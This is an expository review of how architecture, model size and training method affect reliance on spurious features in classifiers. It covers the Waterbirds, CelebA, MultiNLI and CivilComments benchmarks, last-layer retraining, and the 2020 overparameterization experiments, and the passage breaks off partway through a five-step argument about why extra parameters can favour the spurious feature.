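# How architecture and model size affect the core features that networks learn under spurious correlation

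## Spurious correlations, groups and the networks compared

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to assign each photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. A spurious correlation is a pattern in those examples that helps to predict the label but doesn't define it. For example, if most photographs of ducks show a pond, the pond helps to predict the label "duck", but it doesn't help to classify a duck on a lawn. The part of the input that defines the label (here the bird) is the core feature, and the part that accompanies it in the training data (the background) is the spurious feature. Neural networks trained on such data often rely on the spurious feature, and published results appear to conflict on whether a larger network, or a different kind of network, does so less.

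### Waterbirds

Much of the evidence comes from one dataset, Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset and pasted each one onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl are labeled "waterbird", and all other birds "landbird". In the training set, 95 percent of each class has the matching background.

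A group is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. Waterbirds has four groups, with the counts that LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, give for the training and test sets:

| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy of a background-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,225 | 100% |
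| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,225 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% |

The two middle rows are the minority groups, where the usual correlation fails. The last column is for a hypothetical classifier that ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" whenever the background is water and "landbird" otherwise. It is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95 percent, but wrong on every image in the minority groups. Its worst-group accuracy (WGA), the lowest test accuracy over all groups, is therefore zero, while random guessing would get about 50 percent. Some papers instead report worst-group error, which is 100 percent minus WGA.

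The test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds, because at training proportions the minority groups would be too small to measure. The background-only classifier would therefore get 50 percent of the test images right. To estimate how a model does on data like its training data, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training set, which brings the background-only classifier's accuracy back to 95 percent. Most later papers do the same, and "in-distribution accuracy" on Waterbirds refers to this weighted average.

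Real networks do better than the imaginary one, though by less than their average accuracies suggest. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way classified every training image correctly and reached 97.3 percent accuracy in-distribution, with a WGA of 60.0 percent. It must have used the bird to some extent to exceed 95 percent. A low WGA alone is not enough to identify the shortcut, because a classifier that labeled every image "landbird" would also have a WGA of zero, with 77 percent accuracy in-distribution.

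*MaskTune* (2022), which proposes a training method of that name, reports that some landbirds were labelled as waterbirds because their species names were similar, and that some background photographs already contained other birds. The species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026), made for another benchmark on the same bird collection, illustrates how such labelling errors can happen. It lists the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as "water". All three are land birds whose names contain "tern", so the errors probably came from a text search for the seabird of that name.

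It is unclear how much the errors matter. After removing the faulty images and correcting the labels, *MaskTune* reports a WGA of 80.8 percent for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, compared with the 60 percent published in 2019. But these figures come from different training runs, and training details alone can change the result considerably. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) reports 68.8 percent for the same architecture with ordinary training on a dataset with the original group counts. LaBonte and colleagues know of the errors but use the uncorrected version, as most papers do. Results are therefore safer to compare within one paper than between papers.

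### Three other benchmarks

**CelebA hair colour.** The label is whether the celebrity in a photograph is blond, and the spurious feature is gender, since women make up 94 percent of the blond training examples. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

**MultiNLI.** Each example is a pair of sentences, labelled by whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it (entailment) or does neither. The spurious feature is the presence of a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence, which is common in contradictions. The smallest of the six groups, entailment with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

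In **CivilComments**, the label is whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious feature is whether it mentions a gender, race, religion or LGBT identity. Toxic comments contain such mentions more often. The smallest group is toxic comments without such a mention, with 12,731 of about 269,000 training comments.

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy also appears in datasets other than the bird images. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues measured 94.8 percent accuracy on average and 41.1 percent on the worst group for CelebA, and 82.5 and 65.7 percent for MultiNLI. The worst-group figure for CelebA needs some caution because the test set has only 180 blond men, so each one accounts for more than half a percentage point. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, also use CelebA with gender as the spurious feature,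 but they predict grey hair, so their results are not comparable with those for blond hair.

*Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) criticizes Waterbirds and CelebA as very simple two-class problems in which networks learn the spurious feature very early in training. *SpurLens* (2025) describes Waterbirds as synthetic and simplified in structure. Researchers still use Waterbirds, for example in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026).

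### Ordinary training and group reweighting

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), chooses the network's weights $w$ to minimize the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{R}_{\text{ERM}}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ a penalty that grows as the network gives the right label less probability. Groups appear nowhere in the formula. Group reweighting, in the form that Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, use, divides each example's loss by $\hat{p}_{g_i}$, the share of the training data that belongs to the example's group:

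$$\hat{R}_{\text{reweight}}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat{p}_{g_i}}\,\ell(w; x_i, y_i)$$

In Waterbirds, the weight is about 86 for a waterbird on land (4,795 divided by 56) and about 1.4 for a landbird on land. One image of the first kind counts as much as 62 of the second, and all four groups carry the same total weight. This increases the penalty for relying on the background. If the loss simply counts mistakes, the background-only classifier's errors on 240 of the 4,795 images make up 5 percent of the total weight under ordinary training and half of it under group reweighting. The method needs a group label for every training example, but not at test time.

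### What the networks compute

Each network has two parts. A feature extractor turns the image into a vector, called the representation, and a final layer, usually linear, turns that vector into a score for each class. The network families differ in their feature extractors.

A ResNet, or residual network, is a convolutional network. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Early layers respond to edges and colours, while later layers, whose inputs cover more of the image, can respond to a beak or a wing. Unlike a plain convolutional network, a ResNet adds each block's input $x$ to the correction $F(x)$ that the block computes, giving $x + F(x)$, which makes very deep stacks trainable. The network then averages the final block's output over all positions to get the representation.

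Big Transfer (BiT) models are ResNets of a slightly later design (ResNet-v2), pretrained for reuse on other tasks. Ghosal and colleagues use them as the convolutional side of their comparison. ConvNeXt is also convolutional, but its designers borrowed choices from transformers. Its filters are larger and each works on one channel at a time, while separate layers mix the channels. ConvNeXt-V2 adds a normalization step and pretraining in which the network fills in masked parts of images.

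A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches. A 384 by 384 pixel image with 16 by 16 pixel patches gives 576 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. An extra vector, the class token, joins the sequence, and its final value serves as the representation. The sequence passes through a stack of blocks. In each block, self-attention updates every vector with a weighted mix of all the vectors, using weights it computes from the vectors, and a small feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. A patch in one corner can therefore draw on a patch in the opposite corner in the first block, whereas a convolutional network needs many layers to connect the two.

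DeiT has the same architecture as ViT. In the comparison by Ghosal and colleagues, it differs only in its pretraining data and in the data augmentation (random alterations of the images) used during pretraining. Swin changes the architecture by confining attention to local windows, shifting the windows from one layer to the next and merging neighbouring patches as the network gets deeper, which makes it somewhat more like a convolutional network.

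### Width, depth and pretraining

Width is how many numbers a layer computes at each position (its channels, or in a transformer the length of each patch's vector). Depth is the number of layers. The number of parameters (adjustable weights) grows roughly in proportion to depth but with the square of width, because a layer connects every input channel to every output channel. For example, the BiT model R50x3 has the same layout as R50x1 with every layer three times as wide, and it has nine times as many parameters.

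| Family | Parameters, in millions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 18: 11.2; 34: 21.3; 50: 23.5; 101: 42.5; 152: 58.1 | LaBonte and colleagues |
| BiT | R50x1: 23.5; R101x1: 42.5; R50x3: 211 | Ghosal and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | Atto: 3.4; Pico: 8.6; Nano: 15.0; Tiny: 27.9; Base: 87.7 | LaBonte and colleagues |
| ViT and DeiT | Tiny: 5.6; Small: 21.8; Base: 86.1 | Ghosal and colleagues |
| Swin | Tiny: 29 | LaBonte and colleagues |
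| BERT (a transformer for text) | Tiny: 4.4; Medium: 41.4; Base: 109 | LaBonte and colleagues |

Model size increases in different ways across these rows. Only depth increases from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, only width increases from ConvNeXt-V2 Atto to Pico, and both increase from ConvNeXt-V2 Tiny to Base.

Few of these experiments start from random weights, since 4,795 images are not many to learn vision from. Most start from a pretrained network, which has already been trained on a large general collection. For images, this is usually ImageNet-1k, with 1.3 million pictures, or the larger ImageNet-21k. Some papers call the larger set ImageNet-22k, and Ghosal and colleagues give its size as 12.8 million. Fine-tuning then replaces the network's final layer and continues training, normally of all the weights, on the task of interest. Networks with the same number of parameters can differ in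 their pretraining. The Base versions of ViT and DeiT both have 86.1 million parameters, but Ghosal and colleagues used a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k and a DeiT pretrained on ImageNet-1k.

Two findings about the effect of model size under spurious correlation seem to conflict. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues found that, under group reweighting, enlarging a model past the point of zero training error raised its worst-group error even as its average error fell. In 2022, Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned dozens of pretrained networks and fitted new final layers on group-balanced data to measure how well the networks represented the core feature. Large networks such as ConvNeXt Large represented it best.

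## Encoding the core feature and relying on it

The 2020 findings concern the errors of whole networks, while the 2022 findings concern what a newly fitted final layer can recover from the representation. The word "learned" is used for both. A network encodes the core feature to the extent that a simple classifier can recover it from the representation. It relies on the core feature to the extent that its own final layer gives that feature weight in the prediction. Izmailov and colleagues trace worst-group performance to these two factors, and a network can do well on one and badly on the other.

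### A two-feature example

Suppose the representation of a Waterbirds image has two coordinates, $z_1 = c/2$ and $z_2 = s$, where $c$ is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and $s$ is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. The representation fully encodes the bird type, since the sign of $z_1$ gives the label without error, but the background coordinate is twice as large in magnitude. The final layer computes a score $w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2$ and predicts "waterbird" when the score is positive.

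Suppose both weights start at zero and the label is $y = c$. One step of gradient descent on the logistic loss, the usual penalty for two-class problems, moves each weight in proportion to the average of $y$ times its coordinate. For the bird, that average is always 0.5. The background matches the bird in 95 percent of the training images, so its average is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Up to a common factor, the score becomes $0.25c + 0.90s$. On data with four groups of equal size, the background average is zero and the same step gives $0.25c$.

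| Group | Score after a step on the training data | Score after a step on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | −1.15 | −0.25 |
| Landbird on water | +0.65 (wrong) | −0.25 |
| Waterbird on land | −0.65 (wrong) | +0.25 |
| Waterbird on water | +1.15 | +0.25 |

The two classifiers use the same representation, but the first has a worst-group accuracy of zero and the second classifies every example correctly. Much longer training would fix the toy model, because only the bird coordinate can fit the minority examples. A real network has other ways to fit them, which is how the 2019 ResNet-50 could have perfect training accuracy but low worst-group accuracy.

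The sum of a bird part and a background part describes real networks on this dataset fairly well. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, ran a trained ResNet-50 on birds without backgrounds, backgrounds without birds, and the combined images. The scores for the bird and the background added up to roughly the score for the combined image.

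They also generated their own versions of Waterbirds and tested the networks on the same birds against plain grey. With the usual 95 percent correlation in training, WGA was 73.8 percent on ordinary test images and 93.7 percent on grey ones. When they removed all minority groups from training, WGA was 38.4 and 94.0 percent. Removing those examples therefore lowered WGA by 35 points when misleading backgrounds were present, but did not lower it on grey backgrounds. A network trained only on grey-background birds reached 95.5 percent, so the spurious correlation had done little to harm how the networks encoded the bird.

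The same pattern appeared when Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background and the bird was the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4 percent on ordinary images and 93.1 percent on backgrounds alone.

### Last-layer retraining

Removing the background changes the input, and a network may respond to the empty area itself. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also decoded the core feature from the representations of ordinary images. They applied their procedure, deep feature reweighting (DFR), to Waterbirds as follows.

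1. Train the network in the ordinary way, freeze the feature extractor and discard the final layer.
2. Run the held-out images through the frozen network and save each representation, also called an embedding. For a ResNet-50 this is a list of 2,048 numbers. Rescale each coordinate to mean zero and standard deviation one.
3. Balance the groups. The validation set has 467 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background. Taking 133 from every group gives 532 images.
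4. Fit a logistic regression, which is a new linear final layer, to these $m = 532$ embeddings:

$$\min_{v,\,b}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(v^\top z_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\lVert v\rVert_1$$

5. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights. All ten subsets contain the same 266 waterbirds, and only the landbirds change.

The last term of the formula, an L1 penalty, grows with the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. To choose its strength $\lambda$, Kirichenko and colleagues fit on half of the validation data, compare WGA on the other half, and then refit on both halves. On CelebA, averaging three fits raised WGA from about 85 percent for a single fit to 88.6 percent.

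Izmailov and colleagues report that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8 percent on Waterbirds, and that retraining only its final layer (DFR) raised this to 91.1 percent. The representation did not change, so most of the original worst-group error came from how the original final layer weighted the features. The networks also encoded the background, since a final layer fitted to predict it from a similar network's embeddings reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4 percent.

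Training choices can greatly change how much a network relies on the core feature while barely changing how well it encodes that feature. Across eight combinations of learning rate, batch size, augmentation and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), Kirichenko and colleagues found that base WGAs ranged from 24.1 to 76.5 percent, but DFR WGAs only from 88.0 to 93.1. Methods designed for robustness fit the same pattern. Izmailov and colleagues found that group DRO, which uses group labels to minimize the loss of the worst group, had a WGA of about 90 percent both before and after retraining. It had produced a better final layer than ordinary training, but no better features.

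A high DFR WGA doesn't prove that a network learned the core feature from the dataset being studied. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a 0 or 1 in the top half and a 7 or 9 in the bottom half, where the bottom digit defines the label. They trained one network on the top digits alone, so its training didn't require distinguishing a 7 from a 9. A new final layer trained on its features still told the two digits apart with 92.5 percent accuracy. When the bottom half showed cars and trucks instead, accuracy was 61.4 percent. General-purpose features can therefore be enough to classify an easy core feature.

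Retraining does not make every network accurate. For a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds from random weights, retraining raised accuracy from 6.9 to 53.9 percent, which is only slightly better than guessing between two classes.

### Embedding length

In a comparison of architectures, the new final layer isn't the same size for every network. It has one weight per coordinate of the embedding, and the published designs differ in length:

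| Network | Embedding length | Coordinates per retraining image (532 images) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 512 | 1.0 |
| ResNet-50, -101, -152 | 2,048 | 3.8 |
| ConvNeXt Small, Base, Large, XLarge | 768; 1,024; 1,536; 2,048 | 1.4; 1.9; 2.9; 3.8 |
| ViT Small, Base, Large, Huge | 384; 768; 1,024; 1,280 | 0.7; 1.4; 1.9; 2.4 |

Embedding length grows with model size within the ConvNeXt and ViT families, but not across families. ResNet-50, for example, has a longer embedding than the larger ViT Huge. A longer embedding gives the new layer more inputs to use, but also more ways to fit chance patterns in the 532 images.

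Theory from 2025 gives an idea of how much the second effect could matter. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, model the embeddings of two classes as Gaussian clouds with equal noise in every direction and centres at distance $r$ from the origin on opposite sides. They let the embedding length $d$ and the number of retraining examples $n$ grow together with a fixed ratio $\delta = d/n$ below 1. For balanced classes and a squared-error loss, their result for the error rate reduces to

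$$Q\!\left(\frac{r^2\sqrt{1-\delta}}{\sqrt{\delta+r^2}}\right)$$

where $Q(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. With $r = 2$, the error is 2.3 percent when examples are plentiful ($\delta$ near 0), 9.1 percent at $\delta = 0.5$ and 28 percent at $\delta = 0.9$. The classes are equally far apart in all three cases. On this account DFR WGA would understate the encoding in networks with long embeddings, including the larger ConvNeXts and vision transformers.

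The formula can't correct the published scores, however, because it covers classes rather than groups and has no L1 penalty. A ResNet-50 on Waterbirds is also far outside its range, at $\delta = 3.8$. Counting every coordinate of the embedding may exaggerate the problem, too. In a ResNet-34 fine-tuned to recognize straight hair in CelebA, Stromberg and colleagues found that three directions carried 99 percent of the variance of the embeddings. But variance is an imperfect guide to a direction's importance. In the two-feature example above, the bird coordinate has only 20 percent of the variance, and the background coordinate has the other 80.

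The L1 penalty in DFR guards against long embeddings. Without it, Kirichenko and colleagues found that DFR WGA for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds fell from 92.9 to 87.7 percent. Since the way the new layer is fitted can shift the score by five points on an unchanged representation, a gap of that size between two architectures should be interpreted with some caution. Izmailov and colleagues also say that DFR may miss the best linear classifier, and that their default training settings suited some of the vision transformers badly.

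ResNet-50, -101 and -152 have embeddings of equal length, so their scores differ for other reasons. ConvNeXt Large, which had the best DFR WGA on Waterbirds, has a shorter embedding than ResNet-50, so extra weights in the new layer can't explain its lead. The comparison between ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 is doubtful because the embedding length quadruples while the number of parameters barely changes. Cutting all embeddings to a common length before the fit, or repeating the fit with more held-out images, would show how much embedding length affects the scores.

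### Held-out data and group labels

Retraining also uses information that ordinary training lacks. It requires a group label for every held-out image, and the Waterbirds validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice the 56 in the training set. Comparing base WGA with DFR WGA is therefore an unfair comparison of the two methods, even if the gap between them is informative about one network.

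To test how much the held-out images matter, Kirichenko and colleagues instead retrained the final layer on a balanced subset of the original training data. With this version of DFR, worst-group accuracy was 90.2 percent on Waterbirds, compared with 92.9 percent using held-out images. On CelebA, it was 80.7 percent, compared with 88.3 percent. Most of the gain on Waterbirds therefore doesn't depend on held-out images, but they contribute substantially on CelebA.

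Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why last-layer retraining works. Earlier work had reported gains even when the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training data, which suggested that the two-stage procedure itself might help. One candidate explanation was neural collapse, in which a network maps all training images of a class to nearly the same point, so that held-out images reflect its features more accurately. The researchers found no strong sign of it at normal training lengths.

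They then varied the size of the minority groups from 5 to 100 percent of that of the majority groups, separately for the training and held-out data, while keeping the amount of data in each stage constant. For a fair comparison, the ordinarily trained networks got the held-out images as extra training data. Retraining gave clear gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was less balanced. At a given balance, retraining also gave a WGA close to that of a whole network trained on data with that balance.

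This supports the view that DFR reweights features the network has already learned. It also means that a network's DFR WGA depends on the held-out set used. The spurious correlation is 95 percent in a sample from the Waterbirds training set and absent from the validation set, so scores from the two aren't comparable. Hill and colleagues tested only ResNet-50 and BERT-Base, and their check doesn't settle the role of embedding length.

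### Information that the new layer misses

DFR can recover only what a linear layer can decode from the network's final representation. A poor score may mean that the network never learned the core feature, that it encodes the feature in a form that needs a nonlinear classifier, or that later layers discarded the feature after earlier layers had encoded it.

DFR works less well on medical images than on images of birds. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied it to a ResNet-50 that separates benign from malignant skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign training images show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4 to 85.8 percent, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3 to 77.7.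 Le and colleagues calculate the gain in WGA for the group that was worst before retraining, which gives 21 points. WGA usually means the accuracy of whichever group is worst at the time, and by that definition it rose by 13 points, from 64.4 to 77.7.

Le and colleagues then inspected single coordinates of the representation with activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that drive a coordinate's value. Some coordinates responded to the lesion and others to the patch. Mixed coordinates responded to the lesion when it appeared alone, but to the patch when one was present. A linear layer can't separate the two features within a mixed coordinate, and the retrained layer kept some of these coordinates. They acknowledge that the maps may be inaccurate.

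The held-out data may also have contributed to the weak result, so we can't attribute that result to the representation alone. The data had only 60 images per group, or 240 embeddings for 2,048 weights, and Le and colleagues had made one of the four groups by pasting patches onto malignant lesions.

If a network drops core information before its last layer, a classifier with access to earlier layers should do better than one that uses only the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, tested this with all-layer retraining. They joined the features from every layer of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 into one vector, used a penalty to select the most useful features on balanced data, and fitted a new linear classifier to those features.

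| Dataset | WGA, last layer only | WGA, features from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0 ± 0.7 | 88.6 ± 0.5 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3 ± 2.6 | 69.7 ± 1.8 |
| Waterbirds | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.9 ± 0.5 |

The gain on CelebA is clear but small. The gain on the skin images is within the spread between runs, and on Waterbirds the extra features made results worse. Most of the selected features came from the late layers. For a ResNet-50, then, last-layer retraining seems to miss little that a linear classifier could have found earlier in the network. These experiments don't show whether that also holds for a vision transformer, whose earlier layers spread information over hundreds of patch vectors, while DFR uses only the final representation.

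## Wider networks on the same data: the 2020 experiments

The claim that larger models make more errors on minority groups rests on two image experiments that Sagawa and colleagues published in 2020. A year earlier, in work on robust training, they had found that reweighting the groups helped strongly regularized networks but failed in networks that could fit the whole training set. They suspected that adding parameters would do the same damage as weakening the regularization, so they kept the training data fixed and varied model size. All the models in the main comparison used group reweighting, so a photograph of a blond man in CelebA counted 117 times as much as in ordinary training.

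### The two experiments

For the CelebA hair-colour task, Sagawa and colleagues used a ResNet-10, which has fewer layers than the smallest ResNet in the tables above, and varied only its width. The first stage had between 1 and 96 channels, and later stages widened in proportion. A standard ResNet has 64 channels at the first stage, so the widest network was only one and a half times as wide as normal. Each network trained for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) without data augmentation. Worst-group error fluctuated between epochs, so they averaged it over the last ten.

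The width-1 network was too small to fit its training data. Its worst-group error was 12.4 percent on the training set and 25.6 percent on the test set. As width increased, training error fell to zero while worst-group test error rose above 60 percent. The wide networks did worst on blond men, misclassifying more than 108 of the 180 in the test set. The standard error for a group of that size is just under 4 percentage points, much too small to explain a 35-point rise.

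Average test error fell as width increased. The width-1 network, which did best on the worst group, misclassified 11.3 percent of all test images. This is a weak result, since labelling everyone "not blond" would misclassify only about 15 percent of the training images.

The Waterbirds experiment varied size in another way. Sagawa and colleagues passed every image through a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, kept the resulting representation $x$ of 512 numbers, and never changed the ResNet-18 itself. They then expanded these numbers into $m$ random features and fitted a logistic regression to the result:

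$$\phi(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx), \qquad \text{score}(x) = v^\top \phi(x)$$

Each of the $m$ rows of $W$ is a random vector of length one, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. $W$ stays fixed, and training changes only $v$, which has one weight for each random feature. Model size is therefore $m$, which ranged from 1 to 10,000. Once $m$ exceeds the number of training images (4,795), a linear classifier can almost always fit every training label, including those of the 240 birds on the wrong background.

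The lowest worst-group test error was 26.6 percent, from a model with 90 random features and a worst-group training error of 17.7 percent. Among models with zero training error, the lowest was 42.4 percent. Average error again fell as model size increased.

In both experiments, the large models classified every minority image correctly in training but misclassified many new images from the same groups. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorizing, meaning that the model fits an example using details that don't help with other examples.

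### The same models without reweighting

An appendix to the paper repeats both experiments with ordinary training. Worst-group error was high at every model size, above 50 percent on CelebA and about 44 percent on Waterbirds. Average error fell as before, to 4.6 percent at width 96 on CelebA and 4.2 percent at 6,000 random features on Waterbirds.

| Worst-group test error | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
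| Group reweighting, best small model | 25.6% (width 1) | 26.6% (90 random features) |
| Group reweighting, zero training error | above 60% | 42.4% at best |
| Ordinary training | above 50% at every width | about 44% |

On Waterbirds, reweighting lowered worst-group error by about 17 points in the best small model and by less than 2 points in models that fitted all the training data. On CelebA, it roughly halved the error of the smallest network but did not visibly help the wide ones. Large reweighted models therefore did worse than small ones because reweighting helped them less, and they did about as badly as models of any size with ordinary training.

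This is plausible given how reweighting works. On Waterbirds, it gives the 240 minority images half of the total weight. A small model can't reach a low loss without fitting these images, and it can't memorize them individually, so it has to learn a pattern that works in all four groups. A large model can classify most images by their background and memorize the 240 exceptions. Its loss is then close to zero on every image, so multiplying the loss on some of them by 86 has little effect. Simulations and a theorem in the same paper examine when a large model will learn this solution.

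Reweighting requires group labels. For someone without them, these experiments give no evidence that a smaller network would protect the minority groups under ordinary training.

### Regularization

If large models lose the benefit of reweighting because they fit every training example, then stopping them from doing so should restore it. Sagawa and colleagues tested this with an L2 penalty, which adds a cost for large weights to the training objective:

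$$\hat{R}_{\text{reweight}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2$$

In the main experiments, $\lambda$ was 0.0001 on CelebA and practically zero on Waterbirds. With $\lambda = 0.1$, even the largest models no longer reached zero training error. Under reweighting, their worst-group error was much lower, though their average error was higher. The stronger penalty made little difference to small models, and ordinary training still had poor worst-group error at every size.

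They also fixed the Waterbirds model at 10,000 random features and varied the penalty strength $\lambda$ from $10^{-9}$ to 100. The reweighted model had its lowest worst-group error under a strong penalty that kept it from fitting all the training data, and its lowest average error with almost no penalty. With a strong enough penalty, the original trend reversed, and the largest Waterbirds models did better on the worst group than the small ones. Sagawa and colleagues warn that this may hold only for the sizes they tried, because the curves for different penalties could still meet at larger sizes.

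On CelebA, the wide networks improved with $\lambda = 0.1$, but a small network still had the lowest worst-group error, even though none of the wide networks fitted the training set completely. Reaching zero training error therefore can't fully explain the wide networks' higher error there. The strongly regularized networks also trained with a learning rate of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, so the penalty wasn't the only thing that changed. Testing a wider range of penalties might have helped to separate the two effects, but each setting would have needed its own learning rate, and Sagawa and colleagues left this out because of the computation required.

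Together with the control, these results mean that the number of parameters alone doesn't determine worst-group error, even on a fixed dataset. The training objective, the penalty and the method of balancing the groups also matter. When the researchers balanced the groups by discarding majority examples instead of reweighting, larger models did better on the worst group.

### How later papers describe the result

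The models were trained with reweighting, a condition that readers can easily miss. Sagawa and colleagues state it in their introduction but not in their title, and their closing discussion opens with the general claim that overparameterization (having more capacity than a model needs to reach zero training error) increases worst-group error on real datasets.

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) were among the later authors who attributed the trend to the reweighted objective. Their paper, *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, also mentions that ordinary training had done poorly at every size. They reran both set-ups with ordinary training. On CelebA hair colour, worst-group error fell slightly as the network widened, then levelled off near 50 percent. On Waterbirds, it fell as the number of random features grew and stayed around 50 percent beyond 1,000 features. That is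 somewhat worse than the 44 percent in the 2020 control, but it supports the same conclusion. In a third task, where the label was lipstick and the spurious feature was earrings, worst-group error approached 30 percent as width increased. Larger models did not do clearly worse in any of the three tasks.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, likewise describe the 2020 result as a finding about reweighting. They treat the effect of overparameterization under ordinary training as a separate, less well understood question.

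Other papers leave out the training method, which makes the findings appear to conflict. In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) cite one finding that increasing model size past zero training error can harm minority groups, and another, by Pham and colleagues, that it causes no such harm in any setting. They present the second study as more extensive. But the two findings can both be right, because the first comes from reweighted training and the second from ordinary training.

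Maity and colleagues also analyse regression on random features and conclude that overparameterization improves predictions for the minority group. Their main analysis uses an unweighted loss, so it doesn't contradict the 2020 result either. It also assumes that the same input leads to different outputs in different groups, whereas in Waterbirds the bird defines the label in every group. The conclusion also depends on the model. In plain linear regression, they found that overparameterization made minority predictions worse if the data had little noise. They set that model aside because it didn't match experiments with neural networks.

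Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, also state without qualification that overparameterization can hurt minority groups disproportionately, and they present their theory as an explanation of the 2020 finding. The theory covers ridge regression (linear regression with an L2 penalty) and weights every training example equally, so it can't explain why reweighting stops working in large models. They also observe that extra parameters can fail to remove a difference in error between groups, which is closer to the 2020 control result than to the main 2020 result.

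The 2020 study widened a ResNet-10 on CelebA. On Waterbirds, it used the same ResNet-18 at every model size and changed only the number of random features. Increasing model size lowered worst-group accuracy under group reweighting, while ordinary training gave poor results at every size. LaBonte and colleagues incorrectly write that the study widened ResNet-18 networks on both datasets and that this lowered worst-group accuracy under ordinary training with imbalanced classes.

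The mistake about class imbalance matters most, because LaBonte and colleagues study how class balancing changes the effect of model size. Each class in these two datasets consists of two groups, so giving all four groups equal weight also gives the two classes equal weight. On Waterbirds, for example, landbirds make up 77 percent of the training images but only half of the reweighted loss. The 2020 models that got worse with size were therefore already trained with both classes weighted equally in the loss. A reader who relied on the later description might blame class imbalance for the harm and expect class balancing to fix it. The error appears only in LaBonte and colleagues' review of earlier work and doesn't affect their own measurements.

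### What the design leaves out

Neither experiment varied the size of a pretrained network. The ResNet-10s on CelebA seem to have started from random weights, since the paper mentions pretraining only for the ResNet-18 used on Waterbirds. Widening a ResNet-10 gives it more capacity to fit the CelebA photographs, but no additional images to learn from. A larger pretrained network has more capacity and also different features, which it learned earlier from ImageNet or a larger collection. The 2020 results therefore can't be used to predict what happens when someone replaces a pretrained ResNet-18 with a pretrained ResNet-152 or ConvNeXt Large. They also include no transformers, so they can't be used to compare architectures.

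The two experiments vary different parts of a model. Widening the ResNet-10 changed both the features it learned and the final layer that used them. On Waterbirds, the ResNet-18 and its 512 outputs stayed fixed, and adding random features only gave the classifier more random combinations of those outputs.

Sagawa and colleagues also measured only the errors of complete classifiers and did not test how well the core feature could be recovered from a representation. On Waterbirds, all the models took the same ResNet-18 outputs as input, so the experiment couldn't have shown whether larger networks encode the bird better or worse. On CelebA, the representation did change with width, but the wide networks' errors could have come from poor encoding of hair colour or from a final layer that gave it too little weight.

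## Why extra parameters can favour the spurious feature

A network that fits every training image could still classify by the bird and memorize only the images in which the bird is hard to recognize. To explain why wide models seem to rely on the background instead, Sagawa and colleagues propose in their 2020 paper that training favours solutions that memorize few points. Their argument has five steps:

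1. A large enough model can fit every training point.
2. Once it does, the weights in the loss lose much of their influence.
3. Among the solutions that fit every point, training favours one with a small norm, meaning that the squares of its parameters have a small sum.
4. Each memorized point adds to the norm.
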